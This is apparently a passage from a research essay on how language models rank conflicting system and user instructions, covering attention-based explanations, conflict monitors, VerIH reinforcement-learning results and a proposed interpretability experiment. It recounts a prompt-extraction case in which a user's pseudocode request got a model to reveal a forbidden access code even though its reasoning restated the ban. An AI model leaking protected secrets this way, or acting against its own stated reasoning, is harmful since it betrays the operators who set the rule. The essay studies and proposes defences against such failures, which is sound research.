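On the 541 rule conflicts, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly ranked the instructions wrongly when they were close together. As the distance grew, it increasingly failed to mention the system's instruction. Gemma-4-31B showed the same trend but failed less often. On safety, Qwen3.6 mostly ranked wrongly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly ranked correctly and then didn't follow its own ranking. In one safety example, the system message forbade revealing an access code, and the user asked for pseudocode describing the system's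 instructions. The reasoning included the rule that the reply mustn't contain the code, but the pseudocode still contained it.

These groups don't match marking, choosing and acting exactly. Kariyappa and Suh count a misattributed source as a resolution failure, although it is an error in marking. They also define an unnoticed conflict as a resolution failure, but under the rule for assigning the final labels it counts as an identification failure. Some of the growth in identification failures could therefore come from models that mentioned both instructions but missed the conflict. Kariyappa and Suh also caution that a trace isn't always an accurate record of the computation behind it.

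A smaller test resembles the travel assistant's problem. The system message told Gemma-4-31B to respond only in English, and the user later asked it to rewrite its previous answer in French. Compliance with the system message fell from 61.7% with one exchange inserted before the request to zero with eight. Yet when asked in a further message whether the user's request conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, the model answered correctly almost every time.

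In a left-to-right model, the keys and values of the earlier text are the same whether a reply or a question about conflicts comes next. They must therefore have contained enough information to detect the conflict, even where the reply ignored the rule. The failure arose afterwards, perhaps because queries at the start of the reply didn't match the rule about language, or because later layers retrieved the rule but it had too little effect on the reply.

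Kariyappa and Suh used this gap to build two monitors. One has the same model check the prompt for conflicts while it starts its reply. If the check finds a conflict, the monitor restarts the reply with a warning. The other reviews the finished draft and has the model rewrite it if necessary. The better monitor reduced failures on rule conflicts by 81% to 99% across three models. With the monitors on, a larger share of the remaining failures were realization failures.

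### Training models to reason about precedence

Reasoning about precedence can also be trained. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) built VerIH, a set of 7,192 pairs of system and user messages. In half of the pairs, they used a separate model to rewrite the user message so that it conflicted with the system message. They then used reinforcement learning to train a model that reasoned about how the two messages related before answering, and rewarded it if a program found that its answer met the system message's constraint. They also told the model, in a short hint, that it should think about this relationship and that the system message takes precedence.

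The table shows scores on IHEval's conflicts.

| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning and hint | After VerIH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.2 | 32.1 | 34.3 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.1 | 34.8 | 46.5 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.1 | 40.7 | 47.8 | 66.0 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 16.5 | 20.2 | 20.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 42.9 | 71.1 | 91.0 | 92.5 |

Training raised the four smaller models' scores 17 to 23 points above their previous best, but the largest model's by only 1.5. The hint alone had already raised that model's score by 20 points, so it could apply the ranking when prompted. Although every training example had a single turn, the gains carried over to multi-turn conversations, where Qwen3-8B's score rose from 40.6 to 84.5.

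It is less clear that the written reasoning produced the gain. Zheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning during training is necessary, because Qwen3-8B scored 63.5 with reasoning and 45.3 when trained and tested without it. But the untrained model scored 25.1 without reasoning, so training without it added about 20 points, more than the 17 that training added with reasoning. The hint may account for some of the 20, since the untrained model didn't have it. The model trained without reasoning also got worse when the instructions agreed, falling from 78.8 to 57.0, so it may partly have learned to disregard users.

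After the full training, 91.5% of Qwen3-8B's reasoning traces on conflicting instructions discussed how the instructions related to each other, up from 68.1% with the hint alone. Forcing the trained model to reason for longer brought no significant gain. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) extends VerIH to models that also read images. On two safety tests, between 95% and 100% of these models' traces then discussed the hierarchy, but the frequency of this discussion didn't fully explain how safe the models were.

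### What the reasoning reads

A model that reasons in writing still relies on attention. It has to attend to the company's rule to write "the system message requires English", and it has to attend to its own reasoning to act on that sentence. Keys could compete at both points. The first competition could determine which instruction the reasoning mentions, and the second could determine whether the reply follows the reasoning's conclusion or the customer's words.

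Reasoning can also draw attention away from instructions. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that asking models to reason step by step lowered the scores of 13 out of 14 models on IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions don't conflict. Llama-3-8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. When models reasoned first, they attended less to the words that stated the constraints while writing their answers. Some of that drop in attention occurs because the reasoning adds hundreds of keys that share the same total weight.

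The content of those keys also matters, because a trace adds keys for English when it restates the company's rule and keys for French when it focuses on the customer's wishes. *When Context Changes* (2026) describes a similar effect with values that a prompt later updates. The outdated values together can receive more attention weight than the current one, even when the current one remains clearly represented.

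### A proposed experiment

The following design is a proposal with untested predictions. It would suit Gemma-4-31B, which had the largest positive System Authority Delta, with Llama-3.1-8B for contrast. Reasoning would be off at first, and the outcome would be the difference between the scores of "Here" and "Voici" at the reply's opening marker.

The first step is to include or omit the company's rule, the customer's request and the web page's sentence independently, which gives eight prompts. A neutral sentence of the same length replaces each missing instruction, so that positions stay the same. Each prompt also needs a version with the languages swapped, because a model may simply prefer English. Testing other topics, such as length and format, would show whether one mechanism covers them all.

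In every head, record the score and weight of every key, not just those of the instructions. The sigmoid formula for one key extends to $U$, the set of tokens in the customer's request, whose total weight $a_U$ satisfies

$$
\ln \frac{a_U}{1 - a_U} = S_U - L_U, \qquad S_U = \ln \sum_{i \in U} e^{s_i}, \qquad L_U = \ln \sum_{j \notin U} e^{s_j} .
$$

Any change in the request's attention weight splits exactly into a change in its own scores and a change in its rivals' scores. A change in its own scores may mean the request was marked earlier, while a change in its rivals' scores points to key competition.

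A second test would swap only the role part of the keys between the rule and the request, for queries at the marker, and leave the values unchanged. The contrastive method of Lee, Belinkov and colleagues could find that part, and the role probes of Ye and colleagues offer another candidate for it. Swapping random directions of the same size would be a control.

A third test holds the attention weights fixed. Copying all of them from a run without the rule would give the rule the tiny weight of the neutral sentence, so the model could barely use the rule, whichever explanation is correct. It is better to keep the combined weight of the two instructions in each head and split it equally between them. Swapping the languages then shows whether the reply still changes to the one the company asks for.

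The fourth test is to replace the stored keys and values at the customer's words with those from a run without the rule. This removes any mark the rule left there.

The table gives the predicted winner after each intervention, for a model that normally obeys the company.

| Explanation | Role parts of keys swapped | Weights held equal | Request restored from a run without the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
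| Keys compete by role | Customer | Neither consistently | Company |
| Later layer suppresses the request | Company | Company | Company |
| Earlier layer marks the request | Company | Company if the mark changes values, neither if it changes only keys | Customer |
| Rule sends a stronger value | Company | Company | Company |
| Position decides | Company | Neither, if position works through keys | Company |

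Reversing the order of the messages, in models whose templates allow it, tests position directly. The customer should then win if position decides.

Suppression and stronger values give the same results in the table, so telling them apart needs a further test. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) removes, after softmax, what chosen tokens' values add to a head's output, leaving the other attention weights unchanged. Doing this to the customer's request would measure how strongly it pushes the output towards French. If the rule merely has a stronger value, the request's push per unit of attention weight should be the same with and without the rule, and nothing later should cancel it. If a later layer suppresses the request, some head or MLP layer should push against French only when the rule is present.

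To test whether written reasoning settles precedence, researchers can repeat the runs with reasoning switched on and change its conclusion from "so I'll answer in English" to "so I'll answer in French". If the reply switches to French, the model took its answer from the written reasoning. Researchers should then take the same measurements at the point where the model first wrote "English", since keys may have competed there.

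All of these interventions should cover every head first and small groups afterwards, because backup heads can hide the effect of changing one. Even a clean result would apply only to the prompts and model tested. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites a warning from Heimersheim and Nanda that replacing activations shows what contributes to an outcome in a particular set-up, not the model's whole algorithm. Mixed results are also likely. If swapping the role parts of the keys removed half of the company's lead, and the other half remained when the weights were held equal, key competition would produce part of the lead and another mechanism would produce the rest.
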